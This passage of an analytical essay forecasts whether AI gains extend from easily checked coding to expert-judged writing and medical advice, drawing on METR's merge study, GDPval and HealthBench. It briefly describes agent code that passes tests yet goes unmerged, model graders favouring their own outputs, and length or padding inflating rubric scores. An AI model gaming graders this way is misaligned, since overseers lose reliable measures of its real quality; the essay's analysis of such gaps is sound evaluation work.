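METR's figures allow a rough check on the forecast. If the 12-hour horizon of February doubled every 3.6 months, it would now be about 82 hours. A gap of 20 times would put the forecast horizon at roughly ten working months, just short of "years". A gap of 100 times, which the author thought plausible, would put it at about four years, and two decades would need a gap of nearly 500 times. So the lower end of the forecast looks about right and the upper end looks too high, unless horizons on these tasks have grown faster than METR's, as the author expected. A proper test would need a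 set of multi-year projects for which we know how long people would take, and the author doesn't say which projects would count.

The author also noted that the agents' code was of low quality, even though these tasks could hardly have been easier to check.

### The same code, judged two ways

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a change to the code, and the project's tests check whether it works. In March 2026, METR found that the projects' maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed these tests (METR, *Notes*).

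A change can pass every test and still duplicate an existing function, ignore the project's conventions or break something the tests don't cover. METR cautions in its summary against reading too much into the result, because agents might do better with more elicitation or with human feedback. Human contributors usually get comments on a rejected change and try again.

The merge study is about as clean a comparison as anyone is likely to get for the dispute between the widening view and the stall view. When models improve faster at coding than at legal memos, the cause could be the graders, but it could also be the amount of training data, the companies' priorities or the type of person doing the marking. The merge study keeps those other factors the same. A program and an expert judge the same change, written by the same model to one project for the same users, so only the kind of check differs.

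The size of the gap fits both views, though, so we have to use its trend to tell them apart. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 80% of problems and maintainers would merge half of those changes. Its rate of mergeable work is 40%, which is 1.8 lower in log-odds. With β at 0.6, that equals three doublings of the time horizon, or about 11 months of progress at METR's latest pace. If the merged share rises as models improve, agents will meet the expert's standard about a year after they meet the program's, as the widening view predicts. If the share stays at half, an agent that passes every test will still produce mergeable work only 50% of the time, which would be the kind of plateau the stall view predicts, even in the field where AI is strongest.

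### Delegated work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published data on a much messier mixture of tasks, those its own researchers give to coding agents. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters a lot, since people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months.

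OpenAI's November follow-up covers how often agents finished tasks without human intervention. The Rundown AI reported that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The two rates for each month are enough for a rough fit of METR's curve, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

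| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. Between March and October, the researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the gain may come from people learning what to delegate.

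OpenAI's method also limits what its data can show about hard-to-check work. In the September post, an AI agent classified each outcome, and the success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the November figures use the same method, they cover the research work that is easiest to check. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' research judgment and "AI slop", which are problems in work that is harder to check.

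Agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Checkability doesn't explain this gap well, because inference code is fairly easy to check. It should give the same answers as the old code, only faster. It seems at least as likely that the inference tasks were harder.

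### Naam's argument and the replies to it

Naam thinks figures like these show that the famous charts are wrong. Evaluators need tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure, which favors clear-cut problems. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the time-horizon paper, gave a related reason in a note for METR. Developers can train on anything a program can grade, so a benchmark that doesn't overstate models' abilities has to be more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

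Naam compares horizons at 80% success. The extrapolated benchmark horizon for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than either the AI 2027 scenario or the METR trend implied.

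Some critics object to the conversion. Naam derived the benchmark horizons from ECI, Epoch AI's index of combined benchmark scores, and they exceed the 16 hours that METR's older suite can measure. The 33-fold gap that Naam finds when comparing the same models is probably a better guide than the 133-fold one because it requires less extrapolation.

Naam also answers the objection that some delegated tasks are impossible, because researchers ask for things that turn out not to work and that no agent or person could deliver. If 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's data were impossible, removing them would raise the 80% horizon in October from 16 minutes to about 34. If 30% were, the horizon would rise to 78 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 7-fold. Impossible tasks would also make the gap grow over time, because they limit the success rate, and that limit matters more as agents get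 better.

The hours also measure different things. METR's are the hours a newcomer would need, while OpenAI's are estimates of how long a person would take on work that researchers delegate from their own projects. If a newcomer needs three times as long as an insider, the gap shrinks by another factor of three. If 30% of the tasks are also impossible, the remaining gap is only slightly more than twofold, about what the Redwood Research author reported between METR's tasks and typical internal ones. Both assumptions are generous, and nobody outside the companies can check them.

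Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's own index has Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and leading a task under human supervision isn't the same as finishing it alone. Naam replies that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's and that it had METR redact the strongest evidence of acceleration. That is a good reason to want the data, but it doesn't show that Anthropic isn't far ahead.

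Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do unsupervised on real work. But the comparison is a weak test of the stall view, because the context, mix of tasks and method of estimating hours all change along with checkability, whereas much less changes in the merge study.

### Two questions to post

The first question sets the coding baseline, a published number that the ratios for writing, medicine and research proposals can share. By design, it hardly separates the two views, since coding should keep improving under either one.

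| Field | Coding baseline |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the later model's win-or-tie rate on professional software tasks be at least 0.5 higher in log-odds than the earlier model's? |
| Opening date | 15 January 2027 |
| Closing date | 31 December 2027 |
| Source | The software tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, in the version current on the opening date, with software engineers as blind graders and results published by 31 March 2028 |
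| Fallback | Any study with at least 780 independent blind comparisons per model; harder tasks if the earlier model already wins or ties more than 90% of the time |
| Voiding | No qualifying study by the deadline |
| Widening view | 90%, inferred |
| Stall view | 90%, inferred |

Success on OpenAI's delegated tasks rose by 1.05 and 1.28 in log-odds in seven months, so the threshold should be easy to clear, although succeeding at a task isn't the same as matching a professional's work. An identical question closing on 31 December 2028 would give the second reading.

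The second question uses the merge study. It requires both models' changes to be reviewed in the same study, so that differences in maintainers' strictness can't create or hide a rise in the merged share. It also counts only problems where both models passed the tests. Otherwise, a better model's merged share could fall just because it solved harder problems, whose solutions are harder to write well.

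| Field | Mergeable code |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the share of test-passing changes that maintainers would merge be at least 0.6 higher in log-odds for the later model than for the earlier one? |
| Opening date | 15 January 2027 |
| Closing date | 31 December 2027 |
| Source | A repeat of METR's merge study covering both models, published by 31 March 2028 |
| Fallback | Any study in which the projects' maintainers review at least 400 test-passing changes per model, mixed with human-written ones and without authors' names |
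| Voiding | No qualifying study by the deadline, or maintainers would already merge over 90% of the earlier model's changes |
| Widening view | 75%, inferred |
| Stall view | 35%, inferred |

A rise of 0.6 means going from 50% to 65%, or from 60% to 73%. With 400 changes per model, the measured rise has a margin of error of about 0.3, so if the true rise is close to the threshold, the forecast could resolve as yes or no by chance. Maintainers should judge each change as first submitted, because after rounds of feedback the result would depend on the reviewer's patience as well as the quality of the code.

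The chance of a yes is as high as 35% even under the stall view, because code review is one of the best places to train a grader. Open-source projects have years of public records showing which changes maintainers accepted and rejected, and nothing comparable exists for treatment plans or grant proposals. The share of changes merged could also rise through transfer, simply because the models became better programmers. A reader who starts with 50% confidence in the widening view should therefore rise only to about 68% after a yes, but fall to 28% after a no. A no counts for more because if graders can't learn what maintainers want from all those records, they will probably struggle more in fields with fewer.

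## Professional writing and documents: do experts prefer the model's work?

Memos, slide decks and case summaries have the best record of expert-rated quality of any hard-to-check work, mostly from GDPval, the OpenAI benchmark that also supplies the coding baseline. In April 2026, OpenAI's best model matched or beat a professional in 85% of GDPval comparisons. This appears to strongly support the widening view, though much depends on who judged the work and how much of the gain came from fixing layout.

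### How OpenAI built GDPval

OpenAI's researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mostly of computer work. GPT-4o classified each occupation's tasks as digital or non-digital, and an occupation qualified if the digital share was at least 60%. This left 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, editors and software developers, with combined earnings of about $3 trillion a year.

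People with experience in those jobs wrote the tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each writer submitted a request based on real work, usually with reference files, and the finished deliverable. Reviewers checked every task at least three times and returned it for changes until it met their standard. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and a professional needs nearly seven hours on average to do one.

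An expert from the same occupation grades each task by reading the request and the reference files, ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explaining the ranking. One deliverable is the professional's and the others come from models, so each model wins, ties or loses against the professional.

Graders rated 89% of GDPval's requests as well specified, while a manager's real request often leaves the employee to work out what is wanted. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval therefore tests how well models produce a document from a clear brief, which is only part of professional writing.

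### How far the automatic grader agrees with experts

OpenAI also trained a model grader, built on GPT-5, to compare deliverables the way experts do. Each judgment scores 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement on one deliverable is

agreement = 1 − |expert's score − grader's score|

The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

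The trained grader's 66% agreement with experts is weak evidence that it can replace them, even though the gap is only five points. In September 2025 experts usually preferred the professional's work, so always picking it would have matched their choice at least 61% of the time on GPT-5's deliverables and 87% of the time on GPT-4o's. Averaged equally across the seven models OpenAI tested, this rule would have reached at least 63%, even if Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had done as well as Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven. If those two did worse, the rule may have matched or beaten the grader.

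The grader's agreement with experts was also lower on work from the more capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier findings that models favour their own output. This is a problem for using such a grader in training, where it would mostly grade the work of its own successors. Because models now win most comparisons, a rule that always picks the model's work would agree with experts around 80% of the time. Anyone who publishes an agreement rate for a new grader should also publish the rate for this rule.

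### From 39% to 85% in eight months

| Model | Results published | Win-or-tie rate | Log-odds | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 12.5% | −1.95 | Experts |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% | −0.46 | Experts |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% | −0.10 | Experts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | 0.72 | Probably experts |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | 1.41 | Probably experts |
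| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 1.73 | Probably experts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None (rating of 1,748) | | A language model |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None (about 45 points lower) | | A language model |

The September 2025 figures come from OpenAI's paper, except GPT-5's 38.8% (including ties), which comes from CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*. The April 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which labels the row only "wins or ties". Experts probably did the judging, since OpenAI recommends human comparison and treats its automatic grader as a stand-in.

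The win-or-tie rate rose by 1.49 in log-odds over the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, then by 2.18 over the next eight months, up to GPT-5.5, so the monthly pace nearly tripled. Success on the coding work that OpenAI's researchers delegate to agents rose more slowly, by 1.05 to 1.28 in log-odds over seven months of 2026. These are different months and different kinds of test, but neither trend looks like a plateau, and progress on documents doesn't seem to have lagged progress on code.

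Someone who expects a stall could answer that OpenAI published 220 of the tasks in September 2025, so developers have been able to practise on the requests and reference files. If models learned those particular tasks, the scores overstate their skill. But if developers trained on similar tasks with model graders, and experts really do prefer the results, that is what the widening view predicts. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing separate rates for the public tasks and the 1,100 private ones.

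The expert series stops after April. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports GDPval-AA instead of a win-or-tie rate. In GDPval-AA, which is Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, a language model compares the deliverables and each model gets a chess-style Elo rating. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, was 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which means winning about 81% of direct comparisons, a gain of 1.46 in log-odds. Over the same three months, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, rose from 85.6% to 88.8%, a gain of 0.29 in log-odds. The relative progress ratio, which is the first gain divided by the second, is about five.

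That number isn't credible, because the coding gain is well short of the 0.5 that the ratio needs and the model judge's scale doesn't match the April one. GPT-5.5 should beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 73% of direct comparisons based on their win-or-tie rates, but in 96% based on their ratings in the July table. Experts disagree with one another, which pulls the win rates from their judgments toward 50%, while a single model judge can be much more consistent in its choices. Artificial Analysis also runs the models in its own setup, so the judge may not be the only cause of the mismatch.

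GPT-6 Astra followed in September. EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had given no GDPval figure for it. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, although Astra tied for first place on the firm's coding index. Taken at face value, documents got worse while code held up, which is the kind of split the stall view predicts. But Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have done less work on each document.

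### Writing-heavy occupations against software

Calculating the ratio requires separate rates for writing and software, and nobody has published a usable series. Patwardhan and colleagues charted win rates by occupation in 2025 and found that they were near parity in some occupations and low for every model in others. OpenAI must have newer figures, because in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) it relates GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval to how much more often business users chose its strongest models.

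According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the departments where GPT-5.6 improved most also tended to increase their use of frontier models fastest, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7. This is only weak evidence that people at work notice the same improvements as GDPval's graders.

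In September 2025, GPT-5 did best on plain-text deliverables, and Claude did best on everything else, including PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. All the models had low win rates on plain text. Plain-text answers can't benefit from good layout, so this is some evidence that models were weaker at writing than at producing formatted documents. The evidence isn't strong, because the plain-text tasks came from different occupations than the other tasks.

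Until better figures exist, the result can depend on which coding benchmark is used. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the GDPval rate rose from 83.0% to 84.9%, a gain of 0.14 in log-odds. The gain was 0.46 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.22 on OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE. The ratio of the GDPval gain to the coding gain is therefore 0.31 with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is on the stall side of the cut-offs, and 0.63 with Expert-SWE, which is inconclusive.

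GDPval is also too small in its present form. Its 30 software tasks, graded nine times each, provide about as much information as 80 independent comparisons, a tenth of the number needed to estimate the ratio. The coding baseline will probably have to come from the baseline's fallback study. Writing is easier because several occupations can be pooled. Ten occupations with 30 tasks each, graded nine times per task, would provide the equivalent of about 790 independent comparisons. That is just enough and would cost roughly $230,000 per model.

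### A blind test of literary prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty and co-authors, is a much purer test of writing. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree and three AI models (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of each of 50 award-winning authors, including Nobel laureates and Booker Prize winners. Readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written which, and judged them on quality and fidelity to the author's style. One group of readers was 28 people with MFA training, and the other was college-educated general readers.

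When the models worked from instructions and examples in the prompt, the MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on each author's books, meaning they continued its training on those texts. After this, both groups preferred the AI passages, the general readers by a wider margin.

Trained readers ended up preferring the model's writing, which counts against the stall view because literary style is among the hardest parts of writing to check. But the result gives little support to the widening view either, because no grader had any part in the improvement. The model learned by imitating human examples, which Karpathy counted among the ways to improve at tasks that lack a checker. Imitation works only where people have already written the examples, so it might work for a corporate lawyer's memos if the firm kept them all, but not for a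 new kind of essay.

The two groups of readers also differed enough to matter for forecasts. If a developer trains on the preferences of ordinary users, its ratings from users could climb for years while editors see little change. A public poll or chatbot users' votes would then give the wrong answer to a question about expert-rated quality.

AI-detection software flagged 97% of the passages that came from prompting and only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Trained readers may well have recognized the prompted passages as machine-written even without labels. They may have disliked the prose itself or the idea that a machine wrote it. Fine-tuning both improved the prose and hid the signs of machine writing, so we can't tell from the reversal how much each change contributed. Passages of 450 words in somebody else's style also leave out a lot of what editors pay for, such as a structure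 that holds for thousands of words and something new to say.

### What a checklist catches

Business documents will probably improve faster than literary prose because much of what makes them good can be listed, such as answering the question, using the right figures, including the table the client asked for and opening without errors. A developer can turn that list into a rubric reward. A list for an essay would soon include items such as "the ending feels earned", and the quality of the reward would then depend on the grader's taste.

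GDPval's graders recorded why they rejected the models' work, and most of their reasons could go on a checklist. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mainly because they didn't follow instructions. Gemini and Grok also often promised a file and didn't deliver it, or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Black squares appeared in more than half of its PDFs until the researchers prompted it to render each page as an image and inspect it, which eliminated them.

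So some of the climb from 39% to 85% may have come from removing faults like these. Each fault, such as the black squares, can only be fixed once, so if these fixes were the main source of progress, gains should slow as fewer nameable faults remain. The remaining problems would be ones of judgment, where the stall view expects models to struggle. GPT-5's losses in 2025 are consistent with this. When OpenAI asked other experts how bad the losing deliverables were, the most common answer was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were bad or worse.

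A model's work can be the best presented without being the best overall. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that Sol had the highest presentation score of any model on AA-Briefcase, a test of realistic office tasks, but trailed Claude Fable 5 in the overall ranking.

Epoch AI found something similar when Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the kinds of jobs its employees do regularly and scored the results by the standards that apply to employees. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as data analysis and worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still made a crowded chart where the human designer made a simple one. Hong's November follow-up,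 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of the six models it tested met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Models match professionals 85% of the time on GDPval but never pass Epoch's test, which sets a very different bar. A GDPval win requires only that a deliverable be at least as good as one professional's. Epoch wants every item met before it hands over a task, and a human employee might miss some of them too. Epoch's tasks also require models to gather their own context, and GPT-5 did worse at this when OpenAI shortened the prompts.

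The results divide more clearly by whether the brief spells out the desired qualities or a reader has to recognise them than by whether the work is business or literary. Matching a famous novelist's style is a literary task, but training on the novelist's complete works gives a model the equivalent of a very detailed brief. Epoch's chart was ordinary office work, but it mainly required judging what to leave out.

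### What would spoil a resolution

Judges who recognise a model's style are a bigger problem for prose than for spreadsheets, and professional editors are probably better than most people at spotting it. This could bias the results either way, because some editors will mark down anything that reads like a chatbot and others will be impressed by its smoothness. The ratio's rules already require asking each editor afterwards to guess which piece a machine wrote, and the guesses at least show how well the test was blinded.

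The developer also controls most of the data. OpenAI reported a win-or-tie rate in April, another firm's rating in July, and no GDPval figure for Astra in September, by which time that firm's rating had fallen. The reason may be innocent, such as the cost of experts, but a forecast that relied on OpenAI's launch tables would already have lost its source twice. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* reports that several rows in those tables have no values for rivals, and that OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 only with its predecessor on Expert-SWE.

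Independent websites don't remove the problem. Epoch AI takes its GDPval results from the public leaderboard, so it would repeat any error there. Its default chart also shows wins without ties, so a careless resolver could use the wrong number. Artificial Analysis runs its own test, GDPval-AA, but the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it among the additional evaluations. The knowledge-work part of the firm's main index consists of three other tests, so GDPval-AA may not last until 2028.

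Saturation is the hardest of these problems because it can look like a stall in progress. Experts disagree with one another, so even a model whose work was always better would win only about 82% of comparisons, plus whatever it gained from ties. GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% is already near that limit. Some of its losses are probably grading noise, since about 23% of the new ratings in the 2025 check on GPT-5's losses favored GPT-5's work. The limit isn't fixed, because experts agree more when one piece is clearly better. Still, if the win-or-tie rate rose only from 85% to 88% over the next year, it could mean either that progress in writing had stalled or that the test could no longer measure it.

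Patwardhan and colleagues suggest solving this by replacing the human baseline with a strong model. Experts would compare the later model's work directly with the earlier model's, so the test would start from 50% again. If each tie counts as half a win, the log-odds of the later model's win rate equal the gain. The result would no longer show how either model compares with a professional, but the ratio requires only the gain in each field.

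### Two questions to post

The first question applies the relative progress ratio to the kind of writing that GDPval covers. The "writing-heavy" occupations are the ten, excluding software, whose published tasks most often ask for a text document. They probably include lawyers, editors, journalists and compliance officers, and the question's author should list all ten before the opening date.

| Field | Writing-heavy occupations |
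|---|---|
| Question | Will the relative progress ratio for ten writing-heavy occupations be 0.75 or higher? |
| Opening date | 15 January 2027 |
| Closing date | 31 December 2027 |
| Source | The full task set of OpenAI's GDPval, in the version current on the opening date, with blind expert graders and results by occupation published by 31 March 2028; the coding gain comes from the study that resolves the coding baseline |
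| Fallback | Any study with at least 780 independent blind comparisons per model and field; if the earlier model already wins or ties more than 80% of the time in either field, experts compare the two models' work directly in both |
| Voiding | No qualifying study by the deadline, or a coding gain under 0.5 |
| Widening view | 70%, inferred |
| Stall view | 25%, inferred |

The direct comparison will very likely be necessary. GPT-5.5 was above 80% in April, and January's models will be stronger. Outsiders can't rerun the main source's evaluation, because OpenAI has published only 50 tasks for any ten occupations. Even with unlimited graders, 50 tasks provide no more statistical information than about 170 independent comparisons, so an independent study would have to commission its own tasks.

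Under the stall view, the chance of a yes is still 25%, because these are the easiest to check of the hard-to-check tasks and because better reasoning from code and mathematics should help with a compliance report. The chance is only 70% under the widening view because much of the easy progress on layout and instructions may be over. For a reader who starts at even odds between the two views, a yes would raise confidence in the widening view to about 74%, and a no would lower it to about 29%.

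The second question is about the writing itself, in pieces long enough to need a structure. Each writer and each model gets the same brief, word limit and packet of interviews and documents. Without the packet, the test would mostly measure who can do the reporting. The models are prompted but not fine-tuned on a particular author. Chakrabarty and co-authors have already shown that such fine-tuning can lead expert readers to prefer a model's writing, so a yes obtained that way would not be evidence about graders.

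| Field | Commissioned long-form writing |
|---|---|
| Question | Will professional editors prefer the model's piece, or call a tie, in at least 50% of blind comparisons with a professional writer's? |
| Opening date | 15 January 2027 |
| Closing date | 31 December 2028 |
| Source | A study independent of AI developers, with at least 100 commissioned pieces of 3,000 words or more and at least four editors reading each pair, published by 31 March 2029 |
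| Fallback | Any study that follows the same rules and has at least 190 independent blind comparisons |
| Voiding | No qualifying study by the deadline, or writers who received less than their usual rate |
| Widening view | 60%, inferred |
| Stall view | 15%, inferred |

A hundred pieces, each judged by four editors, provide about as much information as 210 independent comparisons, so the margin of error is roughly 7 points either way. A result of 47% or 53% would therefore resolve the question but would be weak evidence that editors prefer either side's work. More pieces would help, but at a dollar a word, 100 pieces of 3,000 words already cost $300,000, not counting the editors' pay. The question includes a rule about pay because a study that paid its writers too little would be comparing the model with hurried work.

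The editors should meet the same minimum as the ratio's other judges and should not have worked with any of the writers, because they might recognise a writer's style. A reader who starts with 50% confidence in the widening view would move to 80% if the answer is yes and to 32% if it is no. The larger risk is that nobody pays for the study, so the question is worth posting only if a funder has agreed to run it.

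## Medical advice: do physicians' ratings and patients' outcomes improve together?

Medicine has an independent check on its experts that memos and essays lack. The patient recovers or doesn't, and a laboratory test may later show what the illness was. In trials so far, physicians who read the records have rated AI-assisted care more highly, but patients' results have not clearly improved.

### How HealthBench turns advice into a score

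OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test models on 5,000 realistic conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). A model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria each answer meets.

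The score is a weighted share of the available points, as in a rubric reward, except that errors subtract points. If a rubric offers 20 points, an answer that earns 15 but loses 8 for recommending the double dose scores 7 out of 20, or 35%. An error that no physician listed doesn't lower the score.

OpenAI compared the grader with physicians on 60,896 physician judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases. The grader scored 0.709 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to spotting met and unmet criteria. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would match them 77% of the time but score only about 0.44 on macro-F1. On a random sample of 3,000 examples, Agnoli and colleagues found that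 the grader agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another, at 0.707 against 0.681. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for GDPval's automatic grader, which may have done no better than a fixed rule.

The check covered only 34 general criteria, though, and most of the benchmark's criteria are each specific to one conversation. It also tested whether the grader reads a criterion as a physician would, not whether a high total means good advice. Two physicians could agree on every criterion and still both prefer the lower-scoring answer.

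Borgohain and Mariathas also found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, while 82% was specific to the case. Missing context in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on criteria about asking the user for more information.

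### Scores and headroom

Scores on HealthBench rose quickly at first. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o, 41.8% for o1 and 59.8% for o3. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, the same models scored 0%, 7.9% and 31.6%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could improve the answers of September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 the models, without any help, beat physicians.

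OpenAI followed HealthBench in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases drawn from the questions clinicians ask at work. The standard score adjusts for length because long answers can sway automatic graders (*InclusionMed*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reproduces the launch scores. The physicians in that comparison had unlimited time and could use the web.

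| Who or what answered | HealthBench Professional score | Points above or below physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models gained only two points on this benchmark, while their win-or-tie rate on GDPval's office documents rose from 39% to 83%. The two-point gain was not a ceiling, since GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher inside a workspace built for clinicians, and LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5. OpenAI may just not have put much work into this kind of question earlier. The Decoder asks how much of the 11 points comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI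 built the benchmark.

Scores could nominally rise by about 40 more points, but the highest achievable score is probably below 100, because no answer will satisfy a grader on every criterion that physicians dispute. Model graders may also be too strict. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, physicians and model graders agreed less often about desirable content than about errors, apparently because physicians gave credit more readily.

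Much of the room for improvement is in completeness. Agnoli and colleagues ran 3,611 HealthBench questions through Google Search and graded the AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of the results. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness. Longer answers would earn some of the missing completeness points, but so would padding with generic safety advice. Where the rubric listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made that claim.

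### What physicians prefer when they don't know the source

Blind ratings by physicians don't depend on the grader, and they mostly favour the models. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated answers to questions about glucose-monitor data from people with diabetes. The model's answers averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' answers 3.58. The gap was widest for empathy (more than one point) and for how easily a patient could act on the advice. Raters flagged a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings for each side. The cases were written vignettes, and the clinician panel was small.

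In another blind comparison, physicians had no significant preference between human and model answers (Ben Shitrit and colleagues, 2026, cited in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, 2026).

Ratings can also conflict with more objective measures of the same consultations. *MentalHospital* (2026) describes a simulated psychiatric clinic in which eight human experts scored 37 percentage points above the strongest medical model on objective measures of competence. In the subjective ratings, the best models scored higher than the experts on diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriate treatment (3.48 against 2.96), while the experts scored higher on interviewing.

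Wrong answers may also persuade physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions with help from a model that cited its sources and was sometimes wrong. Their accuracy rose overall, but they also relied on the model's wrong answers. If a well-cited mistake can change a physician's decision, physicians can presumably also prefer an answer containing one in a blind comparison.

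### What happens when people use the advice

In February 2026, a team led from Oxford published a trial in *Nature Medicine* that tested chatbots with members of the public instead of benchmark questions. The researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people played the patient. Each used one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) notes that the team chose these chatbots because they did well when given the scenario directly. On their own, the models named the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reported that chatbot users made no better decisions than people using other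 methods, such as an internet search.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* offers an explanation. Benchmark cases present the relevant facts already selected and in order, but in a clinic those facts have to be drawn out and organized through an interview. A person with a headache doesn't know which details matter, so the model has to ask. Developers could in principle train this skill, but it is also the part of HealthBench where physicians disagree most about whether an answer succeeded, so a reward for it would be unusually noisy.

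The Oxford trial used older models and people pretending to be ill. There is less evidence from real patients. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that the physicians watching never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds. With so few patients, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%, and the study had no comparison group. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which patients were less uncertain about what care to seek after using a symptom checker.

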